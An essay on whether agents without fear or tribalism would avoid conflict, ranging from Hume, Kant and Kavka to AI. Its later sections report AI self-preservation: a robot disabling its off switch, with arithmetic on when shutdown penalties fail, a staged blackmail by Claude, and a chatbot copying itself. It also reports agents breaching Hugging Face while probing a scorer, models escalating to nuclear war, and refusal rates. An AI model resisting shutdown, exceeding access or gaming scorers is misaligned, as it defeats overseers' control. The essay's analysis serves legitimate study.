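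Institutions inside a country may help too. Sekeris (2010) proposes splitting the decisions to arm and to attack between different people, so that a government can more credibly promise not to do either. Using data from 1975 to 2001, he found that international conflict was more likely when a country's leader or defence minister was a military officer. This supports the proposal only indirectly, because countries that expect a war may be more likely to put officers in charge.

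An enforcer strong enough to punish any attacker would solve the most problems. It could make each side keep its promises about next year's tolls, and it could fine whoever struck first more than the attack was worth. Hobbes called this a common power, and it may be one reason most neighbours in a quiet town can disagree about a fence without violence. Each side would still have private information, but the enforcer could make both accept a court's decision when they failed to agree.

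The enforcer has to be stronger than either side, so both must trust it not to seize what they are disputing. They must also agree on who will control it. Groups shut out of their own government are more likely to rebel, which suggests that people do not regard every government as neutral. Setting up the enforcer is also risky, because the side that disarms first is vulnerable until the other disarms too. Reasoning agents might find a way to disarm in small steps, but their being reasonable does not guarantee that one exists.

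### Expecting an attack without feeling afraid

In the earlier case, whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.65, and the two sides have agreed to take $50 each. A side that strikes while the other waits averages $45, so neither gains by striking if it is sure the other will wait. But a side that waits and is attacked averages only $15, compared with $30 if both strike. Striking is therefore the better choice once the chance of being attacked is above 25 per cent.

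That is fear as expectation, and it works much as it does in the preemptive strike game. Removing fear as emotion would not change the 25 per cent threshold unless it also changed how much the agent minded losing. An agent that could not form the expectation would keep waiting even at a 90 per cent chance of attack, and would average $18.50 instead of $31.50.

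## Whether reason or goodness would end conflict

The two sides in the first-strike example reason well but still attack, because each wants the money for itself and neither cares what happens to the other. But perhaps a really good reasoner would not be so selfish. If thinking clearly made agents care about others, step 3 of the removal claim might still be true, because reasoning well would lead them to peaceful aims once fear and loyalty were removed.

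### Whether reasoning supplies aims

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), denied that reasoning can supply aims. Philosophers had long described a combat between reason and passion and praised people in whom reason won. Hume thought that no such combat could take place:

1. Reason does two kinds of work. It traces relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and it uses experience to find out what causes what.
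2. Arithmetic alone moves nobody. A merchant adds up his debts because he wants to pay them, or to avoid paying too much.
3. Knowing about causes moves nobody either. Learning that a berry is poisonous stops a woman from eating it only if she would rather not be poisoned.
4. Only another motive can oppose a passion, and reason alone provides none.

"Passion" here covers every desire, including quiet ones. According to Wright's *Motivation* (2012), Hume thought that people mistake calm passions for reason. A father who gets up at six to make his children breakfast may feel no surge of love and think he is only being sensible, but he would stay in bed if he didn't care about them. Hume's examples of desires that can be calm include resentment as well as benevolence, so a man might spend 20 years ruining a neighbour without losing his temper.

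If this is right, an agent without fear or loyalty may be indifferent to people rather than kind to them. For example, an agent that wants only to generate as much electricity as possible might find that flooding a valley where 300 people live would produce the most power. It would not fear the villagers or belong to a rival group, but its goal would give it no reason to move them first. This would be harm through indifference, like the factory owner's. But if the villagers blocked the dam, the agent would also have a reason to kill them.

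Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He meant that this preference need not involve a false belief or a bad inference, and he was not recommending it.

The usual objection, which the philosopher Christine Korsgaard made in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986), is that Hume's conclusion depends on his list of what reason does. If people can also reason about what is worth wanting, the argument fails. The philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday gives the objection some support. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday, although he knows that the agony will hurt just as much as it would on any other day and that he will hate it when it comes. He has made no mistake about the facts, but most people would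 call his preference irrational.

I think the example shows that Hume's list may be too short, but it does not show that reason requires kindness. The man neglects his own future pain. Someone indifferent to other people's pain makes the same sort of mistake only if it doesn't matter, rationally, whose pain it is.

### Treating other people as ends

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that reason requires concern for others. He held that a rational agent must always treat humanity, in itself and in everyone else, as an end and never merely as a means. Hiring a plumber uses her as a means, but not merely as a means, because she has agreed to the work for her own purposes. Borrowing her money with a promise you don't intend to keep uses her merely as a means, because she could not agree to that.

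On one common reading, which Korsgaard defends, the argument starts from the premise that any agent acting for reasons takes its own aims to be worth pursuing. Their worth depends on the agent having chosen them, so it must value its own power to choose. Every other rational agent values its own power to choose for the same reason. If that power gives one agent a claim on the others, they each have the same claim on that agent. The dam builder would then be reasoning badly if it drowned the villagers, even if its engineering was accurate.

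The Kantian argument is weakest in its step from valuing one's own power of choice to valuing everybody's. A chess player knows that her opponent has just as good a reason to want to win as she does, but she isn't inconsistent if she doesn't help him. Similarly, an egoist can accept that everyone has reason to value their own power of choice and still care only about hers. Kantians answer that she values her power of choice because it is a power of choice, not because it is hers, but the egoist denies this.

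Philosophers have not settled this dispute. For the removal claim to hold, Kant would have to be right, and agents would also have to be rational in his demanding sense. An agent could design bridges, win at chess and plan a war without being rational in that way.

Kant's rational agents would not give up violence entirely either, though there would presumably be far fewer murderers among them. He thought people could rightly use force to stop someone from wrongfully interfering with another's freedom, and that justice required the state to execute murderers.

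### Moral judgment after brain damage

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes, typically reduces guilt, embarrassment and compassion but leaves intelligence intact. Patients with this damage therefore offer some evidence about what people judge to be right when their emotions are blunted.

Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, compared six of these patients with 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. The researchers described imaginary dilemmas and asked participants whether they would take the action proposed in each. In one, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill everyone they find. A baby starts to cry, and the only way to keep it quiet is to smother it.

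The six patients were more willing than either comparison group to harm one person directly to save several. When the harm was less direct, they answered much like both groups. They also rejected direct harm that served only a selfish purpose, as when a parent wants to be rid of a newborn.

Weaker social emotion therefore went with more approval of killing, which is some evidence against the view that calm reasoners are gentler. But the patients approved of killing when it would save more lives, so they may have been more impartial rather than more callous. Their answers, like those about breaking a stranger's thumb, were also only about imaginary cases.

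The study also doesn't show how people reason without emotion, because these patients still feel plenty of it. Koenigs and Daniel Tranel reported in the same year that patients with this damage were unusually willing to reject unfair offers in a bargaining game, even though refusing left them with nothing. Their refusals look more like anger than calm calculation.

The study does not decide between Hume and Kant either. The patients could have rejected selfish killing because they reasoned that it was wrong, or because some concern for others had survived the injury. They had also grown up with working emotions and learned the usual rules before they were injured. In *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (1999), Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. Both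 stole and lied, showed little remorse and reasoned poorly about moral questions. Perhaps people need certain emotions to learn morality, although two cases are very little evidence.

### Scarcity and limited generosity

An agent with good aims, whether from reason, upbringing or design, may still want something that another good agent wants.

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, Hume traced the rules of property to two conditions. The first is scarcity. People have many needs, nature provides little to meet them, and goods pass easily from one person to another. The second is limited generosity, since people care most about themselves and those close to them. The philosopher John Rawls later called such conditions the circumstances of justice.

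Nobody needs rules about who owns the air, because there is enough for everyone. People wouldn't need rules about who owns bread either if they cared as much about a stranger's hunger as their own. Property rules also depend on scarcity being moderate. Hume thought that when food is so short that most people will starve whatever they do, these rules no longer serve a purpose and people stop following them.

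In his later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume observed that the more affection people have for each other, the less they divide their property. Married people share many of their possessions, and religious enthusiasts have often tried to hold everything in common. He thought the enthusiasts went back to private property only when selfishness returned, sometimes in disguise.

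Generosity limited to one's own family would not end conflict. Hume thought it almost as unfit for large societies as selfishness, because a man who wants the last sack of flour for his children opposes his neighbour just as firmly as one who wants it for himself.

Good people can have conflicting interests. In *Prime Justice*, Estlund (2017) gives the example of two people who each want most of the water in a stream. It would probably be wrong for one of them to take all of it. But even if both are good, they can't both have most of the water, and their goodness may not be enough to determine how they should divide it.

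### Parents who put their own children first

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit showed that if parents each do what is best for their own children, they can make things worse for all the children. This can happen when parents follow ordinary morality, which tells them to give their own children priority.

For example, suppose Ana and Ben live in different towns, and each has a sick child and one bottle of medicine. Each bottle would spare its owner's child 2 days of illness, or the other parent's child 5 days. They cannot consult each other, so each must decide alone whether to keep the bottle or post it to the other. The table shows how many days of illness each child avoids.

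| | Ben keeps his bottle | Ben posts his bottle |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana keeps her bottle** | Ana's child 2, Ben's child 2 | Ana's child 7, Ben's child 0 |
| **Ana posts her bottle** | Ana's child 0, Ben's child 7 | Ana's child 5, Ben's child 5 |

Whatever Ben does, Ana's child avoids two more days of illness if she keeps her bottle, and the same is true for Ben and his child. If each parent does what is best for their own child, each child avoids two days of illness when they could have avoided five.

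Neither parent is selfish or frightened, and neither harms anybody. But the table has the same structure as the first-strike example, with children's health in place of dollars. If attacking first were the best way for parents to secure food for their children, even loving parents who bore no one ill will would have a reason to attack.

Parents who cared equally about both children would post their bottles, because 5 days of health are better than 2, whichever child gets them. The removal claim is partly right here, since preferring one's own child is a kind of in-group favouritism. But few of its defenders seem to mean parental love when they talk about removing tribalism. Ana and Ben could also solve their problem without loving their children any less. If they could talk and rely on each other's promises, they would agree to swap.

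A thousand families who fish the same lake would find it harder to agree on how much to catch than a few families would. If each takes a little more for its own children, the fish stock may collapse and leave all of them hungry.

### Disputes among morally perfect people

James Madison, one of the framers of the US Constitution, wrote that "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." Kavka (1995), in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, disagreed. His "angels" have faultless motives but ordinary human minds. He defined a government as a body that claims the sole right to use force and is strong enough to enforce that claim.

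His first reason is that angels could honestly disagree about whom a moral principle covers, what a moral term means, or how a principle applies to a particular case. Two of them might agree that killing the innocent is wrong but disagree about whether the rule protects cattle.

Kavka's second point is that peace is only one value among others. He compares people who put avoiding a quarrel above everything else to Caspar Milquetoast, a timid comic-strip character. An angel who believes that lives are at stake may think it wrong to give way.

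Kavka then argues that refusing to compromise would spread. He adapts a model from the biologist Richard Dawkins, but his angels learn their behaviour from whoever succeeds instead of inheriting it. He thinks they can do this without acting wrongly, because there is more than one way to be good.

In a version with invented numbers, each angel scores a dispute's outcome from 0 to 10 by how closely it matches what she believes is right.

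| | The other compromises | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Compromise** | 6 | 0 |
| **Refuse** | 10 | 1 |

If nine in ten angels compromise, those who compromise score 5.4 on average, while those who refuse score 9.1. Others copy the ones who refuse, until no angel compromises and they all score 1.

"Avengers" might stop the decline. They compromise with others until someone refuses to compromise with them, and then refuse that person in return. Their success depends on how often the same people meet. If each pair has two disputes, avengers do better than uncompromising angels only when they already make up more than half of the population, but if each pair has ten, about 1 in 42 is enough. Kavka accepts that a society could settle with either group dominant. He also considers "guardians", who shun anyone who refuses to compromise, even when the victim was someone else, but he notes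 that a formal result about this kind of third-party punishment rests on quite restrictive assumptions.

His remaining reason is that a government, like the enforcer in the river example, could hold both sides to a settlement. Its penalties would give even a stubborn angel a reason to yield, and she would know that her opponent faced the same ones.

Kavka called the slide into festering disputes inevitable, which seems too strong. Judging by the invented numbers, avengers would succeed easily in a village where the same 50 people deal with each other for years, but much less easily in a city of strangers. Kavka also assumes that an angel's strategy does not affect how many disputes she has or with whom, but people can avoid a neighbour who never compromises.

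### The case for living without a state

Brennan and Freiman (2022), in *Why not anarchism?*, defend Madison's side. They imagine friends on a camping trip who share their matches and coffee, clean up after themselves and settle disagreements by talking, so they don't need to appoint an armed enforcer. Brennan and Freiman claim only that fully just people would not need a state, not that real societies could work like this.

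They say most arguments for the state tacitly reintroduce the assumption that people behave badly. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, in which a parent may be right to pay a ransom, but only because a kidnapper has done wrong. Similarly, a state that stops theft is useful only where people steal.

Cases like the lake are harder, because the problem can arise even if nobody there is a thief. Rawls thought that even people with a strong sense of justice would need enforcement, since each will contribute only if enough others do, and none can see what the others are doing. Brennan and Freiman answer with a contract in which an organiser asks people for $100 each towards a $100,000 project. If the total falls short, everyone who paid gets the $100 back with a $10 bonus.

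Suppose the finished project would be worth $150 to each person. Someone who pays gains $10 if the project fails and $50 if it succeeds, so the risk that others will not pay gives her no reason to hold back. She could gain more by keeping her $100 and letting others fund the whole project, but a just person would not want to take advantage of her neighbours in that way.

Brennan and Freiman recommend arbitration for honest disputes. When a baseball player and his team cannot agree on a fair salary, each presents a case to private arbitrators, who choose a figure. Good people should be even more willing than ballplayers to accept a fair decision.

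Kavka anticipated this and replied that an angel who ranks some other value above agreement will either refuse to promise to obey the arbitrators or break the promise when that value is at stake. If the arbitrators can force her to comply, they amount to a government.

The last step does not follow. *On the need for social coercion* points out that a coercive institution need not be a government. An arbitrator who holds deposits, like the neutral neighbour in the first-strike example, coerces both sides without claiming a monopoly on force.

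Kavka's main point still holds, though, because an angel might think some cause worth more than her deposit. Brennan and Freiman reply that people who won't accept an arbitrator's decision have no more reason to accept an election result. A state would also give them something new to fight over, since whoever controlled it could impose their principles on everyone else. This is a strong reply, but a government has one advantage over an arbitrator, which is that if it is overwhelmingly powerful, the losers may give up because they cannot win.

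Brennan and Freiman add that when neither side has clearly won the argument, anarchy should prevail, because coercion needs a justification and voluntary cooperation does not. That is a reasonable rule for deciding whether anyone may set up a state, but not for predicting whether people would be peaceful without one.

They also doubt that Kavka's stubborn angels are morally perfect. *Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?*, a blog post on the same debate, explains that Kavka has to describe people who are morally permitted to fight, and others who are permitted to stop them and can do it best by creating a state. But if "morally perfect" means that a person always accepts a fair and peaceful settlement, perfect people are peaceful by definition. We then learn nothing about agents who merely lack fear and tribalism, since lacking those drives does not make anyone perfect.

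*Skepticism about unconstrained utopianism* criticises political theory that starts from morally perfect people. The criticism is serious for practical politics but matters less here. The removal claim is itself about agents who do not exist in ordinary life, so imaginary cases are a fair way to test it.

### From disagreement to violence

Kavka argues convincingly that perfect people would disagree, and plausibly that they would sometimes need coercion, but he does not show that they would be violent.

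Disagreement does not always call for coercion. In *What Is Circumstantial about Justice?*, Estlund (2016) describes three ways a society can settle conflicts. It can have rules with penalties. It can have conventions that people follow without penalties as long as most others do. Or each person can follow the same standard from her own motives, even when no rule or convention exists. For example, two farmers might share a stream on alternate days because a court would fine them otherwise, because everyone in the valley does it, or because each thinks it fair.

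Coercion does not always involve violence. If everybody pays their parking fines because the city could tow their cars, the threat works and nobody gets hurt. Kavka's guardians punish people by shunning them. Even his uncompromising angels might argue angrily by letter for 30 years without becoming violent.

A dispute turns violent only if at least one side thinks the matter is worth injuring somebody for. Suppose one angel believes that cattle have the same right to life as people, and her neighbour, who disagrees, is about to slaughter 200 of them. Most of us would think it right to use force to stop a man from killing 200 people. She may reason the same way about the cattle, and he may think he is entitled to defend his farm. If they fought, the violence would come from moral conviction, although neither of them is cruel, frightened or hostile to a group.

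Uncertainty can have a similar effect. In *Rights, Uncertainty, and State Capacity*, Christmas considers honest people who refuse to submit to anyone else's procedures for settling disputes. Nobody can predict how they will respond if they are accused of a crime or think they are victims of one. He argues that their neighbours may therefore reasonably treat them as threats and use force against them, even though they have done nothing wrong. He thinks this uncertainty is likely without a state but not inevitable.

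Kant made a related argument in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He wrote that people, however good, cannot be secure against violence from each other until they have public laws, because without them each person has a right to do what seems right to him.

Brennan and Freiman expect that in a world of perfectly just people, everyone would come to know that the others were just, much as everyone now knows that people are mortal. The comparison is weak because people have seen others die, but nobody can see a motive, and 20 years of decent behaviour are also what one would expect from somebody waiting for a better opportunity. Besides, even if the farmer were certain that his neighbour was good, this wouldn't reassure him if he also knew what she believed about cattle.

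The cattle example shows only that good motives do not rule out violence. None of this shows how often good people would fight, and most disputes are about matters such as fences and noise, which neither side would kill for.

### A nation of devils

Kant also thought that bad people could live in peace. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he wrote that even a nation of devils could set up a state, provided they were intelligent. Each devil wants laws that protect him but would secretly like to exempt himself from them. The task is to arrange their institutions so that these selfish wishes check each other and the devils behave in public as if they had no bad intentions.

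Kant was claiming that this is possible, not that it is easy. The devils still need someone to enforce the laws, and that person will also be a devil. In an earlier essay, *Idea for a Universal History with a Cosmopolitan Aim* (1784), he had called this the hardest problem facing humanity, because people need a master, but any master they find is another human being who also needs one.

The solution also depends on each devil expecting punishment if he disobeys and wanting to avoid it. He can want this without feeling fear, so a devil who lacked that emotion could still obey the law. But a devil who did not mind losing his property, his freedom or his life would have no reason to obey.

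## Artificial agents without an evolutionary history

Kant's devils obey the law because they want to keep their lives and their property. A machine need not want either, and Zador and LeCun find this reassuring. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), they argue that people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to seize power are confusing intelligence with a drive to dominate:

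1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and use them in pursuit of a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals to dominate others and have more offspring, so people tend to think the two go together.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they did not need to evolve a survival instinct.
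4. Their intelligence can therefore serve whatever goals people set for them.

Zador and LeCun point to elephants, which are among the most intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate.

This is good evidence that intelligence alone does not produce a wish to dominate, but it doesn't show that only natural selection can. Both the argument and Hume's view of reason also allow for an agent that is indifferent to people.

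Zador and LeCun think people will almost certainly use AI as a weapon, and that armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war under human command. Such a robot would kill because it was ordered to, without fear, loyalty or any wish to hoard. This counts against step 3 of the removal claim, unless the claim's defenders can trace all such killing to the drives of the people who gave the orders.

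### Survival as a means

An agent may also protect itself because it needs to exist to achieve some other aim, which makes survival an instrumental goal. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who made a version of this argument in 2008. He predicted that AI systems would have a strong drive to preserve themselves unless their makers explicitly built them otherwise.

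In *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI could be dangerous without those evolved drives, because "the danger arises from the work, not from the reason the work is done". A robot crossing a street to fetch coffee will avoid the trucks, because it can't fetch the coffee if a truck destroys it. More matter and energy would also help with almost any goal, so a machine could gather resources without being greedy.

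The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton makes a similar argument in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). He thinks any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will work out that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects in the same essay that people don't behave like this. If you ask a friend for a cup of coffee, she doesn't try to gather all the world's resources and make sure that nobody can stop her. But she does look before crossing the road, so Mitchell's objection is stronger against unlimited self-protection than against the modest kind in the coffee example.

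How far an agent would go depends on what it stands to gain. Suppose a delivery robot handles 10 parcels a day and could run for 30 days. Its owners plan to switch it off after 10 days, and disabling the switch would take it all of the first day.

| What the robot aims for | Parcels if it leaves the switch alone | Parcels if it disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| The most parcels in total | 100 | 290 |
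| The most parcels today | 10 | 0 |

A robot that fears nothing still has a reason to disable the switch if it aims for the highest total, but not if it aims only for today's parcels.

Boudry relies on this kind of difference in an essay for the website Human Progress. He notes that no chess program resists when someone switches it off just before checkmate. He thinks people should give AI systems only time-limited goals that apply while the system is running and are always subject to new instructions. He also suggests reducing a system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown in any way.

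If the delivery robot aims for the highest total reward, telling it to deliver parcels only while it is running changes nothing, because it can deliver more by running for longer. Boudry's penalty would work if the owners always noticed resistance, but if they noticed it less than about 66 per cent of the time, disabling the switch would still bring the robot more reward on average. The chess program is a better model for a chatbot that answers one question than for an agent that works on a task for days.

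The AI researcher Alex Turner argues on his website, turntrout, that danger never comes from the task alone unless there is no safe way to do it. The world determines which plans would work and how much success an agent must give up to act safely, but the agent's choice depends on how it generates and compares plans. For example, an agent with a strong aversion to lying might accept a lower chance of success, or keep looking until it finds an honest plan. If Turner is right, Yudkowsky and Soares cannot separate the danger of the work from the character of the agent as sharply as they do, though he does not claim that advanced AI is safe.

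This does little to support the removal claim, because the aversion to lying is an additional value that an agent does not acquire by lacking fear, tribalism and a drive to hoard.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues in Quanta Magazine that an artificial system could care about surviving only if it had something like a living body, which breaks down unless it maintains itself. Nothing a language model writes affects whether the model continues to exist. Di Paolo may be right about what caring requires, but a chess program protects its king without caring about it. To protect itself, the delivery robot likewise needs only a way of choosing plans by the number of parcels they deliver.

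### Breeding and natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in a 2023 paper that AI systems already meet the three basic conditions for natural selection. They vary, later systems inherit features from earlier ones, and developers keep and copy some systems more than others. Because natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, he expects competition between companies and between countries to produce selfish AI.

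Boudry and Friederich reply that the outcome depends on who or what does the selecting. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they have, but breeders have made many of them meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from mating. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models in the wild.

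Competition does not have to make products more dangerous either. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators require it.

This is a convincing reply to the idea that any selection leads to selfishness, but it doesn't show that AI will be harmless. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and Boudry and Friederich accept that an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. They use "domesticated" to mean only that people control reproduction. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become dangerously selfish if they began to copy themselves and compete without human control.

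Boudry (2025) concedes in *The Selfish Machine* that sheep and pigs still struggle to save their lives after thousands of years of breeding. Unlike AI developers, though, breeders started with wild animals that already had a survival instinct.

*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in PNAS, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which that control erodes. It reports that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating and deception, even in very simple digital systems. Boudry replied in the same journal that the paper overstates how close such scenarios are.

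Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend their paper in *Reply to Boudry*, arguing that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour and may miss rare disasters. For example, if a system caused a disaster once in every 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks would miss it about 90 per cent of the time. A million tasks would then produce roughly 100 disasters.

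In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds by pointing out that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But a faulty AI system can harm more people than a badly bred dog, which can bite only those near it, because a company can run many copies of the system at once.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation. They accept that this isn't yet evolution but think it could lead to it. Boudry agrees that nobody should release self-replicating agents into the wild. The two sides disagree mainly about how near the danger is, and both accept that blind selection could create it.

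### Group bias in language models

A language model learns from text written by people whose ancestors fought over territory, so it might pick up human patterns of behaviour without going through natural selection itself.

*Truth or Tribe* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Hu and colleagues in which language models showed human-like biases in favour of their own group. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2025) reports similar biases across ten Chinese models and 240 social groups. These results concern the text models produce, and a model can write warmly about "us" without treating anyone badly.

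*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) tested the behaviour of eight language-model agents, split into two groups with arbitrary names, over ten rounds of a game. In the original version, an agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and kept none for itself. The agents strongly favoured their own group.

But much of this bias depended on agents losing nothing by being generous to either side. When agents had to give something up to allocate, their past experience became important. Its effect grew over up to 20 rounds of interaction, then levelled off at a point that differed between models. The researchers conclude that the agents mostly copied the behaviour they had observed and used group labels to extend it to strangers. When a model could track an individual's reputation, that reputation mattered more than the label.

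Tajfel's schoolboys could not give themselves anything either, so the original game shares with his experiment the feature that produced much of the bias. Favouring one's own group in such a game is therefore weak evidence of an underlying attachment to it, though this doesn't show that the boys were merely copying each other.

A model may also refuse to do the task. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B a minimal-group task with or without an assigned personality. In one version of the task, it refused to divide the points in 23.8 per cent of 160 trials when it had no assigned personality, compared with 2.5 per cent when it had an agreeable one and 1.9 per cent when it had a disagreeable one.

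The two opposite personalities thus had almost the same effect on refusals. A researcher who measured bias only in the answers that weren't refusals would be comparing different shares of the model's responses, and might mistake a difference in refusals for one in group loyalty.

These studies suggest that an agent can show something like tribalism without having evolved. They don't show that such an agent has a lasting drive to favour its group, and none of them measured willingness to injure anyone.

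### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash behave when the choices include mass killing. In each game, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither side could see what the other was choosing. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident.

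The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model appeared 14 times, counting its game against itself twice, so 7 per cent is a single case. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in a scenario about fear of a first strike. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from simulated accidents, although it had already chosen extreme actions. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of the games, but signalling includes alerts and posturing and does not necessarily mean using the weapons.

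No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of the models' choices.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17 per cent of its appearances in games without a deadline and in every appearance in games with one. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

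Like the declining side in the bargaining model, a side that will lose for good when time runs out has little to gain by waiting. This could explain the effect of deadlines without fear or hatred, but it doesn't explain why losing models never offered even a small concession.

The models' choices differed from those of real leaders. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in 1962. The models may have drawn more on thrillers and books about strategy than on this history of restraint, but Payne's experiment cannot show where their choices came from. He had also assigned them roles loosely based on the Cold War, one of which had a leader who tolerated risk. The models may also have treated the exercise as a game in which no real people would die.

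The results are therefore poor evidence of what these models would do with real weapons, but better evidence that a system with no evolved drive to fight will not necessarily look for a compromise.

### Harm without hostility

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns that its data were incomplete and that its analysis relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable.

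Nobody was injured, so this was not violence in the narrow sense. But if METR is right about the motive, the agents harmed outsiders for a reason unrelated to dislike. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a task can be reason enough to do harm. It doesn't show that the agents wanted to survive or dominate anyone, or that they would have killed somebody for a better score.

The agents' aim came from a test that people had set, which fits Zador and LeCun's argument, but the incident is hard to reconcile with their assurance that machines will remain under human command.

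### What behaviour can reveal about drives

Some of the best-known evidence of self-preservation in AI systems comes from staged situations. In one simulation, Anthropic's model Claude played an email agent at a fictional company. Claude discovered that the executive who planned to replace it was having an affair, and threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the plan.

Boudry thinks Claude was continuing a story. The scenario contained several obvious hints towards blackmail, and colleagues in it wrote about the shutdown as if a friend were about to die. He thinks models produce whatever fits the situation, so a model in a story about a rogue AI will write like one. He still considers this dangerous, because a model that imitates a blackmailer can do damage if it has access to somebody's email.

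Quanta Magazine makes a similar criticism of an older experiment by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems. Researchers told a chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost" and gave it a document explaining that the company was about to replace it and how it might copy itself to another server. The chatbot then copied itself. The magazine concludes that the chatbot cared about being shut down only because people had told it to.

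That criticism weakens the claim that the chatbot had a survival instinct, but it doesn't weaken Hinton's argument. He predicts that a system will protect itself when it needs to survive to achieve a goal, and an instruction to pursue a goal at all costs creates that need. The result is consistent with both role-play and self-protection as a means to a goal.

Researchers could separate the explanations better by changing one feature of the situation at a time. The table shows roughly what each explanation predicts.

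| Explanation | Shutdown would stop an unfinished task | The task is finished and no other awaits | The story around the shutdown changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Resists if the story suggests it | Resists if the story suggests it | Behaviour changes a lot |
| Survival as a means | Resists | Does not resist | Behaviour changes little |
| Survival as a drive | Resists | Resists | Behaviour changes little |

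Real systems may fit more than one row. A model could learn from stories that a determined agent protects itself, and then protect itself whenever someone gives it a long task. Its behaviour would come partly from human text and partly from the task.

When an experiment is famous, a model's responses may also reflect accounts of it in the training data. Asking the model to explain its decisions does not fully solve this problem, because the reasoning it gives may not have shaped them. Payne recorded his models' reasoning partly to find out whether it did. Straus's interviews with prisoners in Rwanda raised a similar difficulty.

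Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. A system that accepts shutdown in every test may have no reason to resist, or the tests may never have given it one. Behaviour is a better guide to how often a system does harm under particular conditions than to what drives it. Someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a bank account mostly needs to know how often it does harm, but would need to know something about what drives it to predict what it will do in untested conditions.
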